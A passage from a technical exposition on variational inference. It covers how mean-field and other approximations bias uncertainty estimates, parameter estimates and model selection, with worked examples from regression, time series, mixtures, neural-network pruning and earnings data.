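A mean-field q can overestimate uncertainty where a learner makes most of its predictions. In linear regression, the data reduce uncertainty most in the directions in which the training inputs vary most. The mean-field q is too wide in those directions, and predictions for inputs similar to the training inputs depend mainly on them. Odgers and colleagues prove that, if the prior is equally wide in every direction, the predictive variance averaged over the training inputs is at least as large under the mean-field q as under the exact posterior. This average excludes measurement noise, which is the same for both.

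In an extreme case, all the training inputs lie on one diagonal line. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the data reduce it to 0.01 along that line. With two parameters, the mean-field variance along the line is 0.02. With 1024 parameters it is 0.91, because each parameter's variance is the harmonic mean of the variances in 1024 directions, and the data contain no information about 1023 of them. In an experiment with 1024 parameters, the mean-field predictions had the correct centre but were almost as uncertain as if the learner had seen no data.

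Odgers and colleagues rescaled q's variances on several real regression data sets to match the exact predictions as closely as possible. For inputs similar to the training data, they had to shrink the variances. Inputs unlike the training data always needed a larger scaling factor, often one that widened q. A single factor therefore cannot correct q for both kinds of input, and a learner with a mean-field q may be too cautious on familiar inputs and too confident on unfamiliar ones.

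Even a poor q can get some statistics of the exact posterior right, such as its mean. If the posterior is symmetric about a point, and the family of approximations contains the mirror image of each of its members, then reflecting the best q gives an equally good one. If there is only one best q, it must be its own mirror image, so its mean is correct. Marks, Paccagnan and van der Wilk (2026) generalize this argument into a theorem in *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference*. Explanations can still be lost, because a posterior with two mirror-image peaks can have two best approximations, one on each peak.

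The width of an approximation is harder to guarantee than its mean or correlations. In *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference*, Margossian, Rankin and Saul (2025) study approximations that can represent correlations. They prove that for single-peaked posteriors with elliptical contours, the best approximation q has the right mean and correlations, but its overall scale can be arbitrarily too small or too large. They extend part of this result to a funnel-shaped distribution, typical of the priors in models with groups, in which one parameter controls the spread of the others but not their centre or correlations. In this case, q recovers the means and correlations of those other parameters, even though the distribution is asymmetric in the parameter that controls the spread.

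### What other divergences do

The direction of the divergence causes much of the trouble, but Margossian and colleagues prove that minimising something else cannot fully fix it when q is mean-field. If the exact posterior has correlations, a q without them can match at most one of three measures of uncertainty: the variances, the diagonal precisions, or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the overall volume of the distribution. This holds however the learner chooses q.

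The Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9 illustrates the choice of divergence. One alternative to KL(q ‖ p) is KL(p ‖ q), which averages over the exact posterior. Another is the Rényi divergence, whose parameter α moves it from KL(q ‖ p) near α = 0 to KL(p ‖ q) near α = 1.

| Distribution | Variance of each unknown | Precision of each unknown | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 | 5.26 | 0.19 |
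| q from KL(q ‖ p) | 0.19 | 5.26 | 0.036 |
| q from Rényi, α = ½ | 0.44 | 2.29 | 0.19 |
| q from KL(p ‖ q) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each divergence gives the correct value in a different column. KL(p ‖ q) is the better choice for error bars on individual unknowns, even though it makes the distribution as a whole too spread out. The Rényi divergence matches the determinant here, but Margossian and colleagues show that the α this requires depends on the number of unknowns and the strength of the correlations.

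KL(p ‖ q) penalises q heavily for leaving out an explanation, but a q with one peak can cover two explanations only by stretching across both. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) works through this case for two equally probable bell curves. The best single Gaussian has the mean and variance of the whole mixture. If the curves are centred at −5 and 5 and each has a variance of 1, q has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26, so its most probable value is 0, which is very improbable under either curve.

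The alternatives are also harder to compute. Margossian and colleagues had to estimate the averages in KL(p ‖ q) from long MCMC runs, since the exact posterior is unavailable. Their estimates of the Rényi divergence were so noisy that they used it only on small problems. They also examined divergences that compare the slopes of log q and log p. These can drive a variance to zero or infinity. They also do not bound the evidence, so a learner using them would need another way to compare hypotheses.

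For posteriors with many unknowns, Margossian and colleagues cite earlier work in which a richer family of approximations improved results more easily than some alternative divergences did. A Gaussian with correlations would match every column of the table. But it would still have only one peak, so under KL(q ‖ p) it would have to drop one of two well-separated explanations.

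## Parameter estimates drawn to where the approximation is best

Learners often estimate a number, such as an instrument's noise level or how slowly a household's income drifts, instead of choosing from a short list of hypotheses. Each possible value is then a hypothesis, and a common approach is to pick the value with the highest evidence. If the learner instead maximizes a lower bound on the log evidence, and the gap between the bound and the log evidence is larger at some values than at others, the estimate moves toward values where the gap is small.

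### Variational expectation maximisation

The standard algorithm estimates a single best value for each parameter and keeps a posterior over the hidden quantities. For a thermometer of unknown quality, the noise level is a parameter and the true temperature at each reading is a hidden quantity. The evidence for a parameter value θ is the probability of the data under θ, averaged over the possible values of the hidden quantities.

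Expectation maximisation (EM) starts from a guess at θ and repeats two steps. The expectation step computes the exact posterior over the hidden quantities at the current θ. The maximisation step holds that posterior fixed and finds the θ with the highest average log probability of the data and hidden quantities together. Both steps raise the evidence lower bound. After an expectation step, the bound equals the log evidence at the current θ, so any rise in the bound during the maximisation step raises the log evidence by at least as much. Repeating the steps therefore moves θ toward a peak of the evidence.

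Variational EM replaces the exact posterior with the best q from a tractable family, so the expectation step no longer closes the gap. The maximisation step can now raise the bound in two ways: by finding a θ that explains the data better, or by finding a θ whose exact posterior looks more like q. It may do the latter even while the log evidence falls. The algorithm ends at a peak of

bound(θ) = log p(D | θ) − g(θ)

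where g(θ) is the gap that remains after the best choice of q. At this peak, the slope of the log evidence equals the slope of the gap. The log evidence has zero slope at its own peak, so the two peaks coincide only if the gap is flat there.

Balke, Bonhomme and Lamadon (2026), in *Indirect Variational Inference*, derive an approximate size for the resulting bias by expanding the bound around the true value θ₀. With one parameter and plenty of data, their formula becomes

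estimate − θ₀ ≈ −(slope of g at θ₀) / (curvature of the bound at θ₀)

where the curvature measures how sharply the bound bends downward. The size of the gap does not appear in the formula, which is why evenness matters more than tightness, as Turner and colleagues argue. Even a small gap can do real harm if it changes quickly with θ, or if the data say so little about θ that the bound is nearly flat.

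### A worked example with one measurement

Turner and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. A hidden quantity x has a standard bell curve as its prior, and an instrument measures it once, with noise of unknown variance v. The reading is y = 0.4. Averaged over x, the reading has a bell curve centered on zero with variance 1 + v. Since 0.4 is within one standard deviation of zero even without noise, adding noise only makes that reading less probable, so the evidence is highest at v = 0.

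The exact posterior for x has mean y/(1 + v) and variance v/(1 + v). Suppose q is a bell curve with an adjustable mean and a variance fixed at 0.4. The exact posterior has that variance only when v = 0.67, so the bound is exact only at that value of v.

The expectation step sets the mean of q to m = 0.4/(1 + v). The maximisation step then sets v to the average squared distance between the reading and x under q:

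new v = (0.4 − m)² + 0.4

The second 0.4 is the variance of q, which keeps v from falling below 0.4. With this algorithm, v starts at 0.67, moves to 0.426 and then settles at 0.414. Exact EM makes the same first move, but its posterior narrows as v falls, so v continues to 0.313, 0.247 and on toward zero.

| Noise variance v | Log evidence | Gap | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | infinite | minus infinity |
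| 0.2 | −1.08 | 0.26 | −1.34 |
| 0.41 | −1.15 | 0.03 | −1.18 |
| 0.67 | −1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 1 | −1.31 | 0.01 | −1.32 |

The estimate does not reach the point where the bound is exact. Moving from 0.67 down to 0.41 raises the log evidence by 0.07 nats and widens the gap by 0.03 nats. Moving on to 0.2 would raise the log evidence by another 0.07 nats but widen the gap by 0.24 nats.

### Which links an approximation cuts

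In practice, people don't usually fix the variance of q at an arbitrary number, but they often choose a q that treats dependent unknowns as independent. Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, derive the gap for several such choices in a small time-series model. Two hidden quantities drift independently over two time steps, each with a persistence, as before, and a random change called the innovation. At each step an instrument measures only the sum of the two, with some noise.

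In the exact posterior, persistence links each quantity's value at one step to its value at the next. The measurements link the two quantities at the same step, because each measurement depends only on their sum. A q can cut the links between quantities, the links across time, or both. Cutting both gives the mean-field approximation.

Because the model is entirely Gaussian, the gap depends on the parameters and not on the data. The table uses the report's settings of 0.9 for persistence, 0.43 for measurement noise variance and 0.19 for innovation variance. Each estimate is the value of one parameter that maximizes the bound, given unlimited data and the true values of the other two.

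| Approximation | Gap at the true values (nats) | Persistence | Measurement noise | Innovation variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Cuts links between quantities | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| Cuts links across time | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mean-field | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

All three approximations underestimate persistence. Low persistence weakens the links across time, so a q without those links fits better when persistence is low. The q that keeps those links still underestimates persistence, at 0.82, because higher persistence also makes the quantities vary more relative to the noise, which strengthens the link between the quantities.

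The noise estimate is too high or too low depending on which links q cuts. A q that cuts the link between the two quantities favours high noise, because a noisy instrument gives little information about their sum and so links them only weakly. A q that cuts the links across time favours low noise, because a precise instrument nearly fixes the sum at each step and leaves less for those links to add.

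The mean-field q has the loosest bound of the three but the best estimates of both variances. Its gap is the sum of the loss from cutting the links between quantities and the further loss from cutting each quantity's own link across time. At the true noise variance, the first falls at 0.92 nats per unit of noise and the second rises at 0.91, so the total gap is large but almost flat. This is an example of a result that Turner and colleagues call surprising, that simple approximations can produce less bias than more elaborate ones.

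The near-perfect cancellation is luck. If the true noise variance were 1 instead of 0.43, the mean-field estimate would be 0.74, which is inaccurate but still closer than the 1.70 and 0.63 from the other two approximations. The mean-field q is also not best for every parameter, since the approximation with the tightest bound gives the best estimate of persistence. The size of the gap alone is not enough to determine which approximation to use for a given parameter.

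Turner and colleagues also consider a learner that must learn how hidden causes affect what it observes. Two independent causes each influence two instruments, and each cause's weights form an arrow whose direction shows its relative effect on the instruments. If the two arrows point almost the same way, the learner can infer the causes' combined effect from the readings but not how much each contributed, so the causes are strongly dependent in the posterior. If the arrows are perpendicular, the causes are independent in the posterior and a mean-field q is exact.

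A mean-field learner therefore estimates arrows that are too far apart. If both arrows have a known length of 1 and the noise variance is 0.1, the bound can be maximised exactly for unlimited data. The estimated angle is then 58 degrees when the true angle is 30, and 75 degrees when the true angle is 60. Someone who interpreted the causes would conclude that they are more distinct than they are.

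### Underfitting and overfitting in linear regression

Fitting a statistical model involves estimating how much of the variation in the data is pattern and how much is noise. In *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026) prove that the form of q can bias this estimate in either direction. They study Bayesian linear regression, in which each prediction is a weighted sum of features. The hidden quantities are the weights, which have a standard bell curve as their prior. The parameters are the signal amplitude a, which multiplies every prediction, and the noise variance. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as the average variance of the predictions under the prior divided by the noise variance.

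Let Φ be the table of features, with one row for each of N training examples, let m be the mean of the weights under q, and let y be the list of observed outputs. The updates that maximise the bound are

noise variance = ( ‖y − aΦm‖² + a²P ) / N

a = yᵀΦm / ( mᵀΦᵀΦm + P )

The first formula uses the old a, and the second then updates it. P is the variance of the unscaled predictions under q, summed over the training inputs. If q overstates the uncertainty about these predictions, P is too large, so the noise estimate rises, the amplitude falls, and the learner treats part of the pattern as noise. Understating the uncertainty has the opposite effect.

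A diagonal covariance, the mean-field choice, makes P too large. Odgers and colleagues found this overestimate for a fixed model, and Harvey and colleagues trace its effect on the parameters. The exact P is the sum of λ/(1 + ρλ) over the eigenvalues λ of ΦᵀΦ, where ρ is the ratio of a² to the noise variance. The eigenvalues measure how much the training inputs vary in each principal direction. The diagonal P is the same sum taken over the diagonal entries of ΦᵀΦ, which have the same total as the eigenvalues and are always at least as evenly spread. Because x/(1 + ρx) flattens as x grows, a more even spread gives a larger sum.

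If two features give a ΦᵀΦ with 10 in both diagonal entries and 9 off the diagonal, its eigenvalues are 19 and 1. With ρ = 1, the exact P is 19/20 + 1/2 = 1.45. The diagonal approximation gives P = 10/11 + 10/11 = 1.82, about 25% too large.

Harvey and colleagues then turn to two richer forms of covariance:

- **Low-rank plus diagonal.** This q represents the uncertainty in k of the weights exactly, along with how the remaining weights depend on them. It treats whatever uncertainty is left over in the remaining weights as independent. The argument for the diagonal case applies to this leftover part, so P is again too large and the signal-to-noise ratio too low.
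- **Purely low-rank.** This q represents the k weights in the same way but gives the leftover part a fixed, tiny variance. If that variance is small enough, P is too small and the signal-to-noise ratio too high.

Another of their theorems shows that a lower ratio, which makes the learner shrink its weights more strongly toward zero, always raises the mean squared error on the training set. The diagonal and low-rank-plus-diagonal forms therefore underfit, and the purely low-rank form overfits. The theorems compare a single round of updates from the same starting values, so they do not show the result of many rounds.

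Harvey and colleagues tested this on smooth random curves with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, a ratio of about 100. Each data set had only 20 points, and the regression had 1,024 features. For each form of covariance, they started from the true parameter values, ran 1,000 rounds of updates, and averaged the estimated ratios over 500 data sets. The diagonal and low-rank-plus-diagonal forms underestimated the ratio, while the purely low-rank form overestimated it. The bias shrank as k approached 1,024, where both low-rank forms can match the exact posterior. With an unrestricted covariance, the estimate was slightly above the true ratio in the example they plotted, which they consider reasonable for so few data points.

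The bias also undermines the guarantee that q has the correct mean when the posterior is symmetric. Harvey and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds only for a fixed posterior. When the learner also fits the signal and noise levels by optimizing the bound, q can have the correct mean for the wrong parameters, and the predictions change.

### Attempts to repair the regression estimates

Fitting the prior as well, a practice called empirical Bayes, makes the problem worse for the diagonal form, although it is known to prevent overfitting when the learner maximises the true evidence. The update for the prior variance adds up the variances of all the weights under q. This total is too small, even though the variance of the training predictions is too large, so the fitted prior is too narrow, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio further. In Ober's example with 12 features, the fit with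 a full covariance recovered the true prior standard deviation of 0.155, while the mean-field fit gave 0.092.

For the purely low-rank form, empirical Bayes does prevent the overestimate, but it does so by changing the model to suit the approximation. The fitted prior variance falls to the tiny constant that q uses for its leftover part, so in directions about which the data give no information, the exact posterior has the same tiny variance as q.

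Tempering raises the likelihood, or both the likelihood and the prior, to a chosen power. A power above one narrows the posterior. This can offset the excess predictive variance of the low-rank-plus-diagonal form and so correct its underestimate. Harvey and colleagues obtained good fits this way at modest values of k. But the right power depends on how closely q can match the exact posterior, so the user has to tune it for each approximation.

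With 100 features, the diagonal estimate also approached the true ratio as the number of examples grew toward 10,000. All examples share the same weights, so more examples determine them more precisely, and the evidence eventually outweighs the effect of the gap.

The theorems cover only linear regression with this prior and these forms of covariance. Sparse Gaussian processes learn a flexible curve but compress the data into a few summary points, called inducing points. Earlier experiments found overfitting in these models, and Harvey and colleagues conjecture that it has the same cause as in the purely low-rank form.

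In Ober's example of such a model, the error was in the opposite direction. Maximising the exact evidence gave a lengthscale, roughly the distance over which the curve can change appreciably, of 0.415. Maximising the bound gave 1.100 with two inducing points and 0.526 with ten. Two points can summarise a very smooth curve well, so the learner settled on a curve that was too smooth and fitted the data badly. Harvey and colleagues held the lengthscale fixed in their main experiment, so their result for the purely low-rank form may not predict the overall direction of the error when the lengthscale is free to change.

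### When more data do not help: earnings over time

In many data sets, each new case adds new hidden quantities. Balke and colleagues study one example, the earnings of individuals. The logarithm of a person's earnings in a given year is the sum of a persistent component, which drifts slowly, and a transitory shock, such as a one-off bonus. Economists care about the difference because a lasting loss of income affects a household much more than a single bad year does.

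Balke and colleagues simulated 30,000 people over six years, with a persistence of 0.9, and fitted the model with several forms of q. Their results for the main parameters were:

| Method | Persistence | Standard deviation of transitory shocks | Standard deviation of the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Gaussian q with free correlations | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
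| Mean-field q | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Mean-field q, after correction | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Model with no transitory shocks | 0.69 | none | 0.46 |

The mean-field estimate of persistence is about two thirds of the way from the truth to the estimate from a model that ignores transitory shocks. The mean-field estimate of the standard deviation of the yearly innovations is about 0.32, while the true value is 0.2. Persistence and measurement noise are estimated as too low and innovations as too large, as they are when links across time are cut in the two-quantity model.

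Balke and colleagues derive a formula for the gap, which again depends only on the parameters. The gap is about 0.45 nats per person at the true values, but only about 0.03 at the mean-field estimates. The fitting procedure has arrived at parameters that make the years almost independent in the posterior. If transitory shocks are small, each year's earnings nearly determine that year's persistent component, and the neighbouring years add little information.

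A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but the estimate would still converge on the wrong number. Each person adds six hidden values and a further gap, so the total gap grows in proportion to the evidence.

Nearly all of the gap came from the independence assumption rather than from poor optimisation. The study used an amortized q, in which one neural network computes the approximation for every person. Balke and colleagues compared its bound with the best mean-field bound for each person separately and found almost no difference.

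### Correcting the estimates by simulation

The correction in the table, called indirect variational inference, uses simulated data to calibrate the biased estimator. The learner first fits the real data and gets a biased estimate. It then searches for parameter values whose simulated data give the same estimate when fitted with the same method. If data simulated with a persistence of 0.90 reliably give an estimate of 0.76, the learner corrects an estimate of 0.76 to 0.90.

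The search takes a few steps. Let b(θ) be the variational estimate from data simulated at θ, and let t be the estimate from the real data. The algorithm starts at θ = t and repeats

new θ = θ − κ ( b(θ) − t )

where κ, which was 0.6 in this study, controls the size of each step. Suppose that t is 0.76 and that data simulated with a persistence of 0.76 give an estimate of 0.62. The simulated result is too low by 0.14, so the algorithm raises θ by 0.6 × 0.14, to 0.84, and simulates again. Balke and colleagues ran ten such steps on all the parameters together, and the result matched the true values almost exactly. At no point does the method compute the evidence.

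The correction is useful even for a richer q. In a harder simulation, the transitory shocks had heavy tails, so very large shocks were more common than under a bell curve. A tail parameter of 1 gives a bell curve, and lower values give heavier tails. The true value was 0.47, but the estimate from a Gaussian q with free correlations was 0.81 with six years of data and 0.92 with forty. The correction returned 0.47 in both cases.

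Balke and colleagues then applied the methods to annual data from 1980 to 1989 on 741 households in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US survey. One question was whether part of a transitory shock carries over into the next year. The mean-field fit gave a coefficient of −0.26, which would mean a good shock tends to reverse. The Gaussian q with free correlations gave 0.35, and correcting that fit gave 0.26, with a standard error of 0.03. The true value is unknown, but the choice of approximation alone changed the sign of the estimate.

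The correction works only if different parameter values produce different biased estimates, because otherwise the biased estimate doesn't determine which value to recover. If the estimates differ only slightly, small errors in the biased estimate become large errors in the corrected one. The step-by-step search can also fail to converge, especially when q poorly matches the exact posterior. Each step requires a new simulation and a new fit, so the 50 steps for the household data took far more computation than a single fit.

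Because the simulated data come from the model, the correction removes bias caused by the approximation but not bias caused by a wrong model. It also changes only the parameters, so if q is mean-field, the learner's posterior for any one person's earnings still treats the years as independent, and its error bars remain unreliable.

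## Choosing between models with approximate evidence

A learner choosing between distinct models, such as a mixture of two groups and a mixture of three, picks the wrong one if the better model's lead in log evidence is smaller than the amount by which its gap exceeds the other model's. That lead usually grows as data accumulate, so whether more data will correct a wrong choice depends on how fast the gaps grow.

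### A test on 136 candidate structures

Beal and Ghahramani tested model selection by the lower bound, using a problem small enough for them to score every candidate structure. The problem had two hidden variables with two values each and four observed variables with five values each. A structure specifies which hidden variables influence which observed ones, and there are 136 distinct structures. They picked one with 50 parameters as the true structure, drew its parameters once from the prior, and generated data sets of 20 different sizes.

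They compared the bound with two other scores. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is the log likelihood at the best-fitting parameters minus ½ log n for each parameter, where n is the number of data points. Annealed importance sampling, their gold standard, estimates the evidence by moving samples from the prior to the posterior in many small steps.

| Score | Data points needed to rank the true structure first | Time to score all 136 structures |
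|---|---|---|
| BIC | 1,120 | 200 seconds |
| Lower bound | 480 | 575 seconds |
| Annealed importance sampling | 480 | 55,000 seconds |

The times are for 480 data points on a computer of the period. BIC needed more than twice as much data because it penalised complexity too heavily. The sampler did better than the bound on small data sets, but its ranking of the true structure was noisy. It also needed about 5,000 steps before its estimate rose above the lower bound, so shorter runs gave values that were certainly too low.

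These results come from one true structure and one draw of its parameters, because the sampling alone took over 300 hours of processor time. They also cover only the ranking, not the probability that each score would assign to the true structure.

### When the gap stops growing

Blei and colleagues wrote in their survey that choosing models by a bound sometimes works in practice but has no theoretical justification. Cherief-Abdellatif (2019), in *Consistency of ELBO maximization for model selection*, gave a partial justification that holds even if every candidate model is wrong. The result guarantees that the selected model estimates the data's distribution nearly as well as the best candidate, but not that the learner identifies the true model.

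Zhang and Yang prove the stronger property in *Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation*. Under their conditions, the probability of selecting the smallest correct model approaches one as data accumulate. The reason is that the mean-field gap settles at a constant:

gap → ½ log( det diag(V_c) / det V )

V is the information matrix, which measures how precisely one observation determines the parameters. V_c is the same matrix for a learner that could also see the hidden quantities, and diag(V_c) keeps only its diagonal. The number of observations does not appear in the formula.

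Linear regression with known noise has no hidden quantities apart from the weights, so V_c equals V. The gap is zero for a model with one feature, but for a larger model that adds a second feature whose correlation with the first is 0.99, it approaches −½ log(1 − 0.99²), or 1.96 nats. This multiplies the odds against the larger model by about 7. If the second feature improves predictions by 0.01 nats per observation, about 200 extra observations offset the gap.

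Overcoming a handicap takes much more data when the rival is a correct model with needless parameters. In the long run the rival predicts as well as the true model, and each needless parameter lowers its log evidence by only about ½ log n nats after n observations. Suppose the smaller model's gap is 5 nats larger than its rival's, perhaps because somebody programmed it in an awkward form. If the rival has one needless parameter, this penalty reaches 5 nats only after about 22,000 observations. Overcoming a handicap of 3 nats takes about 400.

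In these cases, more data correct the choice of model but not the odds. If the gaps settle 3 nats apart, the reported odds are wrong by a factor of 20 at every large sample size. This error hardly matters to someone who only needs to choose a model, but it matters to someone deciding whether a dangerous possibility has a probability of one in a thousand or one in twenty thousand.

### Mixtures with too many components

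Zhang and Yang exclude singular models, in which even unlimited data cannot determine all the parameters. A mixture with a surplus component is singular. If the data come from one bell curve and the learner fits two, the second can have zero weight and any centre, or both can have the same centre and any weights.

Wang and Yang (2024), in *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation*, work out what happens to the bound. Their q treats the parameters as independent of the records of which observation came from which component. Each component has d parameters, and the prior on the mixing weights has a parameter φ, with small values favouring weights near zero. For large n, each surplus component lowers the bound by about

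min( φ, (d + 1)/2 ) × log n

The two terms in the brackets correspond to two ways of handling a surplus component. The learner can empty it, which requires a weight of about 1/n or less. The prior probability of such a small weight is roughly proportional to n to the power −φ, which gives a log penalty of φ log n. Or the learner can let the surplus component share observations with another one. It then has to estimate d extra parameters and an extra weight, each with the usual penalty of ½ log n. Maximising the bound selects the option with the smaller penalty, so surplus components empty out when φ is below (d + 1)/2.

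The exact evidence contains a smaller penalty, because the exact posterior can combine all these arrangements and the dependences within them. For data from a single bell curve of known width, the exact log evidence favours a one-component model over a two-component model with φ = 1 by about ¼ log n, but the bound favours it by about log n. With 1,000 observations, and ignoring terms that don't grow with n, the odds should be about 6 to 1, but a learner using the bound gets about 1,000 to 1.

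The larger model's gap therefore grows without limit, but selection still succeeds. The bias favours the smaller model, which is the correct one here. If there are two groups, the data's support for two components grows in proportion to n, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. Wang and Yang prove that the selected number of components converges to the true number for any positive φ. The choice of φ still matters when there is little data. In one of their simulations with 50 observations, φ = 1 led to the correct number of components and φ = 6 led to too many.

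### Pruning parts that the data do not rule out

Emptying a surplus component is sensible, but a lower bound can also favour removing parts that the model needs or that the data barely constrain. MacKay pointed out this problem in a 2001 note, *A problem with variational free energy minimization*. When two mixture components overlap, the exact posterior correlates their centres with the uncertain assignments of observations to components. A factorised q cannot represent these correlations, which adds to the gap between the bound and the log evidence. Emptying one component removes the uncertainty about assignments, and with it that part of the gap. The empty component's parameters return to their prior, which q can often match exactly.

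Neural networks show the same effect. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted a network with 50 hidden units to data on Boston house prices, using a mean-field q. Only 11 of the units affected the predictions. For each of the other 39, q was concentrated near zero for the outgoing weight and had returned to the prior for the incoming weights.

When an output weight is zero, the unit's incoming weights don't affect the predictions, so their exact posterior is the prior. The approximation q can match it exactly, without any penalty. The house-price data have 13 inputs, so setting one output weight to zero removes the penalty for learning 13 incoming weights. During fitting, the bound kept improving, while the predictions for the training data improved at first and then got worse.

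Trippe and Turner also simulated data from a network with 50 hidden units and started q at the true weights with little uncertainty. Many units still disappeared, so a bad starting point was not the cause. With only a few observations, an exact learner would be very uncertain about most output weights, but the mean-field learner became confident that they were near zero. Pruning decreased as the number of observations rose from 5 to 25 to 100.

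Whether pruning damages predictions is less clear. On six small data sets, Trippe and Turner compared the mean-field q with a simpler one whose variances were fixed, which cannot prune in this way. The simpler q predicted new cases clearly better on one data set, scoring −0.70 nats against −1.00. The other differences were small, and the mean-field q did better on two of the data sets. Some researchers regard pruning as useful because it compresses networks. In one earlier experiment, removing up to 98% of the weights of a digit-recognition network raised its error rate only from 1.24% to 1.39%. Trippe and Turner still consider pruning a shortcoming of variational inference. A compressed network can predict well even if the data don't support the learner's certainty about its structure.

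*Tackling Over-pruning in Variational Autoencoders* (2017) studies networks that describe each image with a short list of hidden numbers, called units, and then reconstruct the image from them. It reports that only 30 of 50 units stayed active on images of handwritten digits. Units also became inactive in models that underfitted the data, where the extra capacity would have been useful. Inactive units almost never became active again, so an early loss can be permanent even if later data would justify using the unit.

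Adding data may not help if the model also grows. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) proves that, as the number of hidden units tends to infinity, the penalty for departing from the prior pulls every output weight toward zero. The exact posterior of such a network behaves very differently.

### When the gap grows with every observation

The rate at which the gaps grow can be compared directly with the rate at which evidence accumulates. Let the true model gain an average of ε nats of log evidence over its rival per observation, and let its gap grow by δ nats more per observation than the rival's. After n observations, its lead in the lower bound is about

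n × (ε − δ)

If δ is larger than ε, more data make the learner more confident in the wrong model. A difference of 0.05 nats per observation adds up to 10 nats after 200 observations, which multiplies the odds against the true model by about 22,000.

The next table gives the true model's lead in nats when ε is 0.03. A negative number means that the learner prefers the rival.

| Extra gap of the true model | 50 observations | 200 observations | 1,000 observations |
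|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact evidence) | 1.5 | 6 | 30 |
| Constant at 3 nats | −1.5 | 3 | 27 |
| log n nats | −2.4 | 0.7 | 23 |
| 0.02 nats per observation | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.05 nats per observation | −1 | −4 | −20 |

A gap that grows in proportion to the data therefore doesn't always make the learner choose the wrong model. With a gap of 0.02 nats per observation, the learner picks the right model but counts only a third of the evidence for it.

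Hidden quantities are a common source of such growth, since each new observation often brings its own. In a simple mixture, the hidden labels are independent of each other once the parameters are known. If q treats the labels as independent of the parameters, the loss on each observation is roughly proportional to the remaining uncertainty about the parameters. That uncertainty shrinks like 1/n, so the total loss over n observations stays bounded in a nonsingular model. In a time series, the hidden values depend on each other directly, even when the parameters are known. A q that ignores this dependence loses about the same amount at every time step, so the total keeps growing.

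Consider a quantity that drifts with a persistence of 0.9 and has a variance of 1, measured once a day with noise variance v. A rival model has the same variances but no persistence, so each day is independent of the last. All parameters are known, and the learner has only to decide which model is right. A mean-field q is exact for the rival but not for the true model. With persistence L, the gap and the evidence both have exact long-run formulas, and the true model's average lead in the lower bound comes to

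½ log( (1 + v) / (1 + v − L²(1 − v)) ) nats per observation

This is positive when v is below 1 and negative when v is above 1, whatever the persistence. For L = 0.9 the numbers are:

| Noise variance v | Lead in log evidence, per day | Gap, per day | Lead in lower bound, per day | Lead in lower bound after 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 31 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
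| 2 | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.12 | −24 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.24 | −0.20 | −40 |

With v = 2, an exact learner would have about 17 nats of evidence for persistence after 200 days. The mean-field learner has 24 nats of evidence against it, and its error grows daily. Precise measurements prevent this reversal because the links across time then add little information, as in the earlier time-series examples.

Wang and Titterington (2004), in *Lack of consistency of mean field and variational Bayes approximations*, found a similar dependence on noise in mean-field parameter estimates for linear time-series models. They proved that the estimates converge to the true values if the noise variances are small enough, but not in general. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *Structured variational inference in Bayesian state-space models*, restored convergence with a q that keeps the links between hidden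 values at different times, though it still treats the hidden values as independent of the parameters. In the drift example, keeping these links makes q exact, and the learner chooses correctly.

The proofs of success and failure are compatible because Zhang and Yang assume that the observations, with their hidden quantities, are independent given the parameters, while Wang and Titterington study models in which they are not. But independent observations are not enough. In the earnings study by Balke and colleagues, the people were independent, but the total gap still grew with the number of people because the mean-field q treated each person's years as independent of one another.

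A different formula for the evidence needs a similar condition. Zens and Steel (2025), in *Scalable Variable Selection and Model Averaging for Latent Regression Models*, use the fact that the evidence equals the prior times the likelihood divided by the posterior density, at any value of the unknowns. They replace the posterior with q and evaluate the formula at q's mean, so the error depends on q's density at that point instead of an average over q. Their proof that this selects the right model requires the hidden quantities to drop out of the formula correctly, at least in large samples. The condition holds for many models in which the hidden value fully determines the observation, such as a yes-or-no answer that depends on whether a hidden score is above zero. It typically fails when the observation is random even given the hidden value, as in some models of counts. In their simulations,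 the method still selected models well in such cases, so the condition may be stricter than necessary.

A learner can predict well and still have these problems. *A Note on the Accuracy of Variational Bayes in State Space Models* (2021) compares several variational methods for time series. Methods that did not approximate the hidden states estimated the parameters more accurately than those that did, but their predictions often differed only slightly. Someone who checked only the forecasts could easily miss a badly wrong belief about the process that generated the data.

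### When summaries discard what separates the models

Some models, including many models of how populations split and mix genetically, are easy to simulate but have likelihoods that nobody can compute. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) avoids computing the likelihood. The learner draws a model and its parameters from the prior, simulates a data set, and keeps the draw if the simulated data resemble the real data. Each model's share of the kept draws estimates its posterior probability. Since whole data sets almost never match, the learner compares a few summaries, such as averages.

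Robert, Cornuet, Marin and Pillai (2011), in *Lack of confidence in approximate Bayesian computation model choice*, warned that summaries can lose the information needed to choose between models, even when they retain everything about the parameters within each model. For example, counts might follow either a Poisson distribution or a geometric one, which is more spread out for the same average. In both models, the sum of the counts contains all the information about the unknown parameter, but it doesn't record how spread out the counts are.

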